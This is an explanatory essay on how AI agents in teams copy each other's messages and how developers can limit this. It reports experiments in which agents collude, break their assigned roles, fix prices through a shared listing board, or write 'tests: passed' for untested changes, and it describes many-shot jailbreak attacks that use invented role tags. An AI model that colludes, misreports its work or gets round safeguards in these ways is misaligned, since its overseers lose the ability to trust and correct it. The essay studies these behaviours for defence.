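Agents that can see what their peers gained may copy successful behavior solely for the gain. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had eight agents decide over three rounds whether to collude. Colluding multiplied an agent's capital by 1.2 if enough others joined and by 0.8 if too few did, while staying out left it unchanged. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and the results.

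The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B, some of which the researchers had trained not to collude. When success required four colluders, one training method cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1%, and another cut it to 35.7%. But collusion then increased over the rounds, as it did when only two colluders were needed. In one group of trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

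When success required six or eight colluders, collusion fell, often to almost nothing. This is hard to explain by imitation alone, because agents in those groups also saw peers collude in the first round, but they saw the collusion fail. In their written reasoning, the agents used the previous round's count to predict whether enough others would join, which also suggests they were doing more than imitating. To isolate imitation, the researchers would have to show agents the same choices without the results.

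The results of a second experiment are harder to explain as a simple payoff calculation. Eight agents negotiated a number over six rounds, some told to raise it and the rest to lower it. They still got feedback, because they scored and commented on each other's proposals. Agents broke their instructions more often when the split was very uneven, such as seven against one, and the lone agent was especially likely to give in. Untrained Qwen agents and GPT-4.1-mini agents broke their instructions more often as the rounds went on, while Qwen agents trained to keep to their roles stayed fairly consistent. An agent in a small minority gets poor results from its own proposals, which could make it change its behavior without copying anyone.

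Han and colleagues also tested single agents, in a setting like the coding team's morning of trivial jobs. The agents solved easy mathematics problems that didn't require a coding tool, then moved on to hard ones. After five rounds, one trained version of Qwen3-4B had gone from using the tool on 57.3% of hard problems to 17.2%, and its accuracy had fallen from 59.2% to 45.2%. Using the tool lowered the reward, so the agents had also learned from their rewards that it was usually wasteful. In a team, each agent would read about its colleagues' easy successes as well as its own.

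### Agreement without copying

Agents built on the same model often act alike even before they read each other's messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a team of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of project, although they could have coordinated to avoid the overlap.

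Since the agents started together, a simpler explanation than copying is that the model gives that name about 60% of the time in that situation. Anyone who saw only the finished branches might still conclude that one agent had picked the name and the others had copied it. A developer could tell shared training from copying by running some agents in isolation and running several separate teams, as the table shows.

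| Cause of agreement | Agents in isolation | Agents within one team | Different teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training | Already agree | Agree | Same result |
| Copying, no initial preference | Disagree | Agree | Different results |
| Copying that amplifies a weak preference | Lean slightly one way | Agree | Same result if teams are large |

The same result in every team is therefore ambiguous, and only a comparison with isolated agents shows whether communication added anything. For the coding team, that means rerunning the morning's jobs with an empty channel. If the reports get just as short, the agents are responding to the jobs or to their own earlier notes, not to their colleagues.

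Agents can also agree because they share the same information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option. Each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and these facts combined favored the right option. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In the groups that chose wrongly, agents may have deferred to an apparent consensus or failed to mention what only they knew, and the final vote looks the same in both cases.

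Anthropic's pricing experiment is harder to classify. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

A listing works as a peer message here, but a seller has a commercial reason to match a rival's price, and copies of one model with identical costs might arrive at the same price independently. An experimenter could post an arbitrary price, such as 13.47, and see whether the others adopted it. Even then, they might be following a competitor for profit. Following the price even when it lost them money would be better evidence of imitation.

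Agents that read each other's messages don't always become more alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents shared a forum while looking for security flaws in software. They built their own tools and came to specialize in different kinds of flaw. An agent gained nothing by repeating another agent's discovery, whereas agents in a naming game succeed by choosing the same name.

### Large teams and agent social networks

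Agents now work in teams large enough that, according to the theory, tiny biases matter. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a run in which a lead agent and 999 helpers produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. With 1,000 agents and η at 0.5, Tanaka's formula implies that a bias of only 0.0005 in log-odds would make the favored label win 73% of the time.

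That formula assumes random pairs and a choice with no right answer, and most of this team's work didn't fit those assumptions. The lead assigned tasks, and software checked every proof, so a faulty argument could not succeed just by becoming popular. But the software didn't check how the agents worded their notes, so a phrase could still catch on that way. A developer looking for drift in a team like this should probably start with the things that nothing checks.

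Researchers can study much larger groups of agents outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but they disagree about how much these agents influence one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found little influence. The content of an agent's posts changed only modestly over time, agents that interacted directly did not become more similar, and no agent had a lasting influence on the rest.

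*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they converged on the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. They posted more after a post received many upvotes, and the more they interacted, the less they resembled the personas their profiles described. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because agents could follow a community's habits while writing about different things. Several of the *MoltNet* results could also have causes other than learning from peers. An agent that departs from its persona may be returning to the model's default style. A thread that starts with hostile posts may be about a divisive subject, which would produce conflict whatever order the posts came in.

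*Form Without Function* (2026) supports the idea of a default style. It compared Moltbook before and after the platform changed its instructions to agents. Strict rules quickly changed how much the agents posted and commented, but the agents largely ignored softer guidance. Their uniform vocabulary and flattering tone stayed the same, so the paper attributes these to the underlying models. A visitor could easily have mistaken both for habits the agents had picked up from each other.

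Weak influence on Moltbook doesn't imply weak influence in a work team. *Form Without Function* describes agents without persistent memory or real goals, and an agent that doesn't keep other agents' posts in its prompt can't accumulate examples from them. The coding agent still has all forty notes in its prompt when it writes its report. A platform could measure influence between its agents directly by randomly choosing which posts each agent sees and comparing what the agents write afterwards.

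## How to reduce the effect

A developer who finds that peer messages are changing an agent's behavior can edit what enters the prompt, rewrite the agent's instructions, retrain the model, or monitor the agent and step in when needed. It makes sense to start with the prompt because editing it takes an afternoon and is easy to undo, whereas training needs access to the model's weights and can change other behavior. Most published tests of these remedies use wrong answers, harmful requests or simulated games, so we can only infer how well the remedies would work on a habit like leaving out a warning.

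### Fewer messages and fresh sessions

The simplest remedy is to show the agent fewer messages. With the values used so far for the coding team (a 2% baseline, γ of 0.5 and α of 0.3), the belief model predicts that the agent omits its warning in 94% of runs after forty brief notes, but in 15% if the software shows it only the last eight. A fresh session goes further by starting the agent with an empty conversation.

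In Arike and colleagues' trading simulation, drift grew with the length of the history, and removing the history stopped this. Nam and colleagues measured how much accuracy a clean prompt preserves across six multiple-choice tests. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 58% with a clean prompt, 48% after one earlier mistake and 38% after five. Gemma-2-2B averaged 41%, 24% and 16%.

Restarting an agent should return its accuracy to the level measured with a clean context, but only if the agent needs nothing from the deleted text. In these tests, the deleted text contained only mistakes. A coding agent that restarts also loses its record of what other agents have finished, and coding agents in *The Handoff Tax* did worse without a more capable model's transcript.

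*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes a compromise made in developing an agent called Manus. Manus's software removes text from the prompt only if the agent can get it back. For example, the software can drop the contents of a web page as long as it keeps the address. The coding team's software could likewise move old notes to a file and leave only the file's location in the prompt.

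Editing old text also costs money. Model providers can store their processing of the start of a prompt and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. According to Ji, stored input for Claude Sonnet cost $0.30 per million tokens in July 2025, compared with $3 for new input. Changing a single token cancels the discount for everything after it. With a 50,000-token prompt, an edit near the beginning would raise the input cost of the next call from about 1.5 cents to 15 cents. Removing notes in batches, or keeping them near the end of the prompt, is therefore cheaper.

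Starting a fresh session doesn't help for long if the channel stays the same. If a team posts forty notes in four hours, the agent sees eight new ones within an hour. The habit may also survive in shared memory or in colleagues who have already adopted it.

### Summaries and required fields

A summary can keep the facts in the notes without repeating their wording and format. The agent would see a list of finished jobs with the files each one changed, instead of forty copies of "Done, works". A separate guide, also titled *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, recommends treating other agents as tools that return structured answers, instead of having a "manager" and a "designer" chat with each other.

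A fixed structure also helps the coding team in another way. If every report has a required field for test status, an agent that copies its colleagues' reports will copy the field too, so it can't leave out the test status just by being brief. But it might also copy the value, and after forty reports with "tests: passed", it could write the same about a change it never tested. Software should therefore fill in this field from the test log wherever it can.

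Summaries can also lose details, as Mazumder and colleagues found, or turn the habit into an explicit rule, like a lesson in shared memory.

It is less obvious whether a summary should include mistakes. Ji recommends leaving failed actions and their error messages in the prompt because the agent is then less likely to repeat them. This seems to conflict with Nam and colleagues' finding that earlier mistakes lowered accuracy, probably because a failed command comes with an error message, while nothing in Nam and colleagues' prompts marked the wrong answers as wrong. Pakhomov and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a note pointing out an earlier error helped the next model. But labeling mistakes doesn't always work, since small coding models often rewrote nearly the same failed program.

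### Varied formats

Ji also describes agents copying their own action patterns. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because its prompt was full of them. The developers addressed this by varying the prompt slightly, with different templates, alternative phrasing and small changes in order or formatting. Ji reports this as practical experience and gives no measurements.

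This remedy could backfire for the coding team. Varying the notes weakens some patterns, but it makes any feature that stays the same easier to pick out. If the software rephrased "Done, works" in forty different ways and none of them mentioned testing, the missing warning would be one of the few things the notes still had in common. Varied notes may also have more effect than identical ones, since Hu, Luo and colleagues found that repeated copies of an assertion eventually stop having any effect. To keep the model from dropping the warning, the developer has to vary whether the notes contain one.

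### Counterexamples

A counterexample is a demonstration of the opposite behavior, in this case a note that includes a warning. The general form of the belief model counts both kinds. If K notes omit the warning, J notes include it, and N is the total, then

log-odds = *b* + γ(K − J)N^(−α)

If none of the 20 brief notes includes a warning, they add about 4.07 to the starting log-odds of −3.9, and the agent omits its own warning in about 54% of runs. If five of the notes include a warning, K − J is 10, so they add only about 2.04 and the omission rate falls to about 13%.

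| Notes in the prompt | Omits warning |
|---|---|
| 20 without a warning | 54% |
| 20 without, 5 with | 26% |
| 15 without | 36% |
| 15 without, 5 with | 13% |
| 8 without | 15% |
| 6 without, 2 with | 6% |

Replacing five brief notes with counterexamples therefore helps much more than deleting them, which would leave the rate at 36%. But these figures are extrapolated, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the model only to uniform examples.

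One reason for doubt is that a model may not weight all examples equally. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) distinguishes the share of examples that an experimenter has altered from the weight the model gives them. The rate would be about 21% instead of 13% if each of the five counterexamples counted half as much as a brief note, and about 5% if each counted twice as much.

A fixed share of counterexamples also loses its protective effect as the channel grows. If a quarter of the notes include a warning, the agent still reaches the crossing point, but after about 50 notes instead of 19. Notes with and without warnings cancel out at any channel length only when half the notes include a warning. Counterexamples therefore work best when combined with a limit on how many notes the agent sees.

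The choice of counterexamples probably matters as well as their number. A report that warns about an untested change to important code contradicts the rule "be brief" but fits "be brief when the job is trivial", so it helps the agent tell the two rules apart. A warning about a spelling correction would contradict both rules and might teach the agent to warn about everything, which could soon lead its colleagues to ignore the warnings.

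Counterexamples must also be true. If the software generated a false report of an untested change, another agent might waste time testing it or hold back a release. The developer can avoid this by using real reports from finished jobs, clearly dated and labeled as examples. Dai and Patel found that later examples had more influence, so putting the counterexamples last may help.

### More explicit instructions

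An explicit instruction can clarify what a series of examples leaves ambiguous. In the trading study, Menon and colleagues noticed that agents often had nonzero drift scores even when their messages agreed with their assigned goal. Based on the transcripts, they suspected the system prompt was unclear, so they added an explicit requirement to use the entire budget, including the money in stocks the fund already held. They compared the original and revised prompts over the ten steps after each model took over from a drifting GPT-4o-mini.

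The explicit prompt helped GPT-5-mini most. The model consistently kept fully to its goal, which it had trouble doing with the original prompt. Most other models drifted about as much as before or slightly less, and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more.

The added requirement mainly addressed the models' failure to sell inherited stocks, which looks more like inertia than imitation, so the result is weak evidence that instructions can stop a model from copying examples. Examples can also override an instruction, as they did in Sinha and colleagues' tests, where Gemma 3 stopped writing out its steps.

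For the coding team, an instruction like "report clearly" leaves as much room for interpretation as the original trading prompt did. A better instruction is "If you have not run the tests since your last change, say so, even if other reports are shorter." It specifies the condition, the required action and the examples that might seem to justify an exception. A one-sentence instruction is easy to add, but the developer still has to test whether the agent follows it after forty notes.

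### Repeating the prompt or stating traits

If an agent follows an instruction less as the conversation grows, the obvious remedy is to repeat it. Chang and colleagues tested this in their three-player games with a malicious player. In one condition, they repeated the player's system prompt just before each reply. In another, they also added statements of the model's own initial traits.

To find these traits, the researchers gave each model the yes-or-no questionnaires before the game and kept any trait on which it scored above 0.85. They then drew random statements from the questionnaires for those traits and told the model that it adhered to them. For an agreeable model, one statement was that it is important to treat people with kindness and respect. The table shows how Machiavellianism scores changed over the games.

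| Added before each reply | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-72B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.36 | +0.25 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| System prompt | +0.45 | +0.38 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| System prompt and trait statements | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.19 | +0.01 |

Repeating the system prompt often made the change worse. Adding trait statements worked better than repetition alone in 33 of 40 comparisons, across ten pro-social or anti-social traits in each of four models. Some changes remained, though: Llama's agreement that the end justifies the means still rose by 0.20, compared with 0.31 when the researchers added nothing.

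Chang and colleagues say repetition failed because a system prompt doesn't describe everything about how a model behaves. The player's prompt didn't mention kindness or cooperation, so repeating it could not reinforce those traits. A simpler explanation is that the prompt began by calling the model "a competitive game player", so every repetition reminded it to compete. The result therefore doesn't show that repetition is harmful in general. Manus regularly rewrites its to-do list so that its goals appear at the end of the prompt, and Ji reports that this helps keep the agent on task, though again without measurements.

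The trait statements may only supply opposing evidence. In the belief model, each one could act like a counterexample and push the log-odds back toward the initial behavior. The effect of frequency fits this explanation. When the researchers added the statements with a probability of only 25% at each turn, Machiavellianism rose by 0.39 in Llama and 0.26 in DeepSeek, about the same as with no added message. But an instruction would also work better if it appeared more often and closer to the model's reply, so this result doesn't show whether the statements work as evidence or as instructions.

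A bigger problem is that the researchers drew the statements from the same questionnaires they used afterward to measure the traits. A model that has just read that it values kindness is likely to agree with similar statements, whether or not it would treat another player any better. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method changes a model's underlying preferences or only its surface behavior. A stronger test would draw the statements from one source and measure the players' moves. It would also include pro-social statements that the model had not endorsed at first, to check whether it matters that the traits are the model's own.

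The games provide a little evidence about how trait statements affect performance. In three of the four models, the measured player won more often with trait statements than with repetition alone. The fourth, gpt-oss-120b, won 20% of its games with trait statements and 41% with repetition alone, although its trait scores hardly differed between the two conditions. A developer should therefore check that other agents' messages are changing an agent's behavior before adding trait statements.

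For the coding team, the equivalent of a trait statement would be a line just before each report, such as "You tell the team when a change is untested." This line describes what the agent does in 98% of runs when the channel is empty. Repeating the whole system prompt would be riskier, particularly if it also includes instructions to work fast and keep messages short.

### Training against many examples

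Training could make the model less responsive to unwanted examples, which means a smaller γ in the belief model. Halving γ would move the coding agent's crossing point to about 50 notes, while lowering the baseline tenfold would move it to 37.

Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the slope of the many-shot jailbreaking curve in Llama-3.1-8B by training the model on about 4,000 examples. Earlier training had left the slope almost unchanged. The examples included long attacks, ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles. In each attack, a fake assistant repeatedly answered harmful questions or insulted the user, and the model learned to end with an appropriate reply.

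The researchers combined this training with input cleaning, in which software strips genuine role tags from a user's text. An attacker then has to mark the fake assistant's turns with invented tags, and the model is less likely to treat turns marked this way as its own. The researchers believe their training flattened the slope, when earlier attempts had not, because half of the attacks in it used invented tags.

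Two other language models judged replies given after 48 examples of insults. They rated only 3–4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97–100% of the trained model's. Input cleaning alone raised the figure to 27–46%. On one set of harmful questions, cleaning alone brought it to 99%, but the researchers suspect that this small model had trouble reading the invented tags. A more capable model might still recognize the pattern.

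The training did not damage in-context learning on a task where the model had to work out a rule about odd and even counts from examples. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before. But its style got worse. In long, harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies in 52–59% of comparisons and the trained model's in 18–23%.

This training teaches a model to recognize insults and harmful answers, but a brief report such as "Done, works" is neither. To keep the model from leaving out the warning, a developer would need training examples in which a series of accurate, brief reports comes before a job that requires a longer one. Input cleaning is easier to apply to messages between agents. When one agent hands its conversation to another, the software can remove the assistant tags so that the second agent doesn't receive the first agent's words as its own.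 However, the experiments on role separation showed that changing the tag doesn't guarantee that a model will discount the text.

### Training with planted errors

Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, to train three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question and a wrong answer, either from the user or in the assistant's earlier turns. The models earned a reward for answering correctly anyway.

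When the prompt contained the assistant's earlier mistakes, accuracy was on average 43% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, and it was 60% higher when the prompt contained a user's mistake. These gains are relative, so a rise from 50% to 60% would count as 20%. A second training method, which taught the models to prefer correct answers over wrong ones, improved accuracy by 34–35%.

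The averages combine very different results. With three mistakes in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B averaged 62.8% on three tests of social reasoning after training with planted errors, compared with 24.8% after ordinary training. Qwen3-4B gained nothing on the tests of logical reasoning. Without extra training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, when its prompt contained no mistakes. With three mistakes in the prompt, it scored 16.9% both before and after training with planted errors. Resistance learned on one set of questions therefore didn't always transfer to another.

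Some of the gain may also not come from resisting mistakes, because training probably taught Gemma-2-2B something about answering test questions too. On a graduate-level science test with four options per question, the model scored 13.6% with a clean prompt before training and 33.8% with three mistakes in the prompt afterward. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the original model may often have failed to give a readable answer.

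The method did not reliably improve self-correction. In a separate test, the models had up to three attempts at each question and could see their own previous attempts, but received no feedback. On the science test, Gemma reached 34.9% after training with planted errors and 26.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, but the two Qwen models improved by only about one point. Nam and colleagues point out that a model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems it can't solve anyway. Learning to ignore a bad answer only restores the ability the model already had, which isn't enough to solve those problems.

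This result matters for agents because an agent's own messages also stay in its prompt. A coding agent trained to ignore other agents' bad examples might still copy its own earlier brief reports. The developer should include both kinds of example in training, then test the agent on each kind separately.

### Monitoring

A developer can also run the replay procedure on a schedule, such as once a week and after every model update. Distinguishing a 2% omission rate from a 20% rate takes about 44 independent runs with the notes and 44 without, while distinguishing 2% from 9% takes about 160 of each. A small weekly test can therefore easily miss the beginning of a shift, although it will catch a large one.

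Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring the contents of agents' prompts during long jobs and testing agents in long simulations before release. For the coding team, a simple program could count how many reports the agent has seen since the last one with a warning. This count measures only exposure, not whether the agent has changed, but it takes almost no compute and could trigger a replay test.

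A monitor could also examine the model's internal activity. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed monitoring and controlling character traits with persona vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to those traits. A developer could build one for the coding agent the same way as a steering vector, by comparing the model's activity when it omits warnings with its activity when it includes them. The monitor would then measure how far the activity moves in that direction as notes accumulate.

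The belief model suggests why this could reveal the effect early. Five notes raise the log-odds of an omission by about 1.5, which takes the omission rate from 2% to 9%. Counting omissions would not easily detect that change, since the agent still includes its warning in most runs. If the internal signal followed the log-odds closely, it would change even in the runs where the agent includes the warning.

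Bigelow and colleagues used their vectors to steer models and did not test them as monitors, so using them that way calls for caution. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers of the network. A vector calculated from prompts that already contained examples pointed in a noticeably different direction from one calculated without any, so a monitor calibrated on an empty channel could become less accurate as the channel fills with messages. Leaving out one kind of warning is also much narrower than a personality trait and may not have a clear direction of its own. A developer who uses a model only through a provider's interface usually can't see its internal activity.

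Monitoring can detect a shift in the model's behavior but doesn't prevent it, so it helps only if someone has decided in advance how to respond to an alert, such as by clearing the channel or having a person check the agent's work.

### What a model loses when it ignores examples

Any remedy that makes a model respond less to examples in general also makes useful examples less effective. Suppose the coding team starts marking which tests fail at random, and the agent would otherwise do so in only 2% of its reports. Halving γ to preserve the testing warning for longer would also delay the agent from adopting this practice by the same number of notes.

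That can be a large loss, because well-chosen transcripts nearly doubled the number of tasks that Gupta and colleagues' agent completed. Examples can also correct what a model learned in training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) studies this in models that process images, with up to 32 examples in the prompt. The experiments used examples with balanced labels where possible, so a model couldn't improve just by copying the most common answer.

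Ackerman and Panickssery ran into this trade-off when they tried steering instead of training, adding vectors meant to help the model tell a user's text from its own. Every version was either too weak to stop the attacks or so strong that it also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. Their training largely avoided this problem, probably because insults and harmful answers are easy to tell apart from useful examples. An accurate two-word report is harder to tell apart from them.

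Training with planted errors has a similar risk. If every planted answer is wrong, a model can earn its reward by rejecting whatever answer it is shown. It might then reject a colleague's correct warning that the test suite skips the payment code. A developer can reduce this risk by planting correct answers in some prompts and rewarding the model for accepting them. The developer should then test the trained model on both kinds of answer, because a score for resisting wrong answers doesn't measure whether the model still accepts correct ones.

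Changes to the prompt mostly avoid this drawback because they don't reduce the model's ability to learn from examples. Counterexamples depend on that ability, since a model that ignored other agents' reports would also ignore reports that contain warnings.

### A choice for the coding team

The team's software can check whether anyone has run the tests since the last change to the payment code. If no one has, the software should add the warning to the report so that it doesn't depend on the agent. The agent may still pick up the habit of leaving warnings out, but readers will see that the change is untested.

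Software can't check every caveat. For example, the agent might have guessed what a customer wanted or copied a tax rate it wasn't sure about. Each report should therefore have a required field for anything the agent is unsure of. The prompt should show only the last six reports, then two real reports from riskier jobs in which an agent admitted a doubt, and then the one-line reminder. If such caveats follow the same curve as the testing warning, the agent would omit a caveat in about 6% of runs after these eight reports, compared with 94% after forty brief notes.

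The developer should confirm this with a replay test, since the 6% comes from a formula that nobody has tested on mixed examples. Telling 6% from the 2% baseline takes about 370 runs per version, which is worth doing once before relying on the new layout. After that, 44 runs per version each week would detect a return to 20%. Training isn't worthwhile at this stage. If the rate stays well above the baseline, the developer should give payment jobs to a fresh agent that sees the code and the job description but not the channel.
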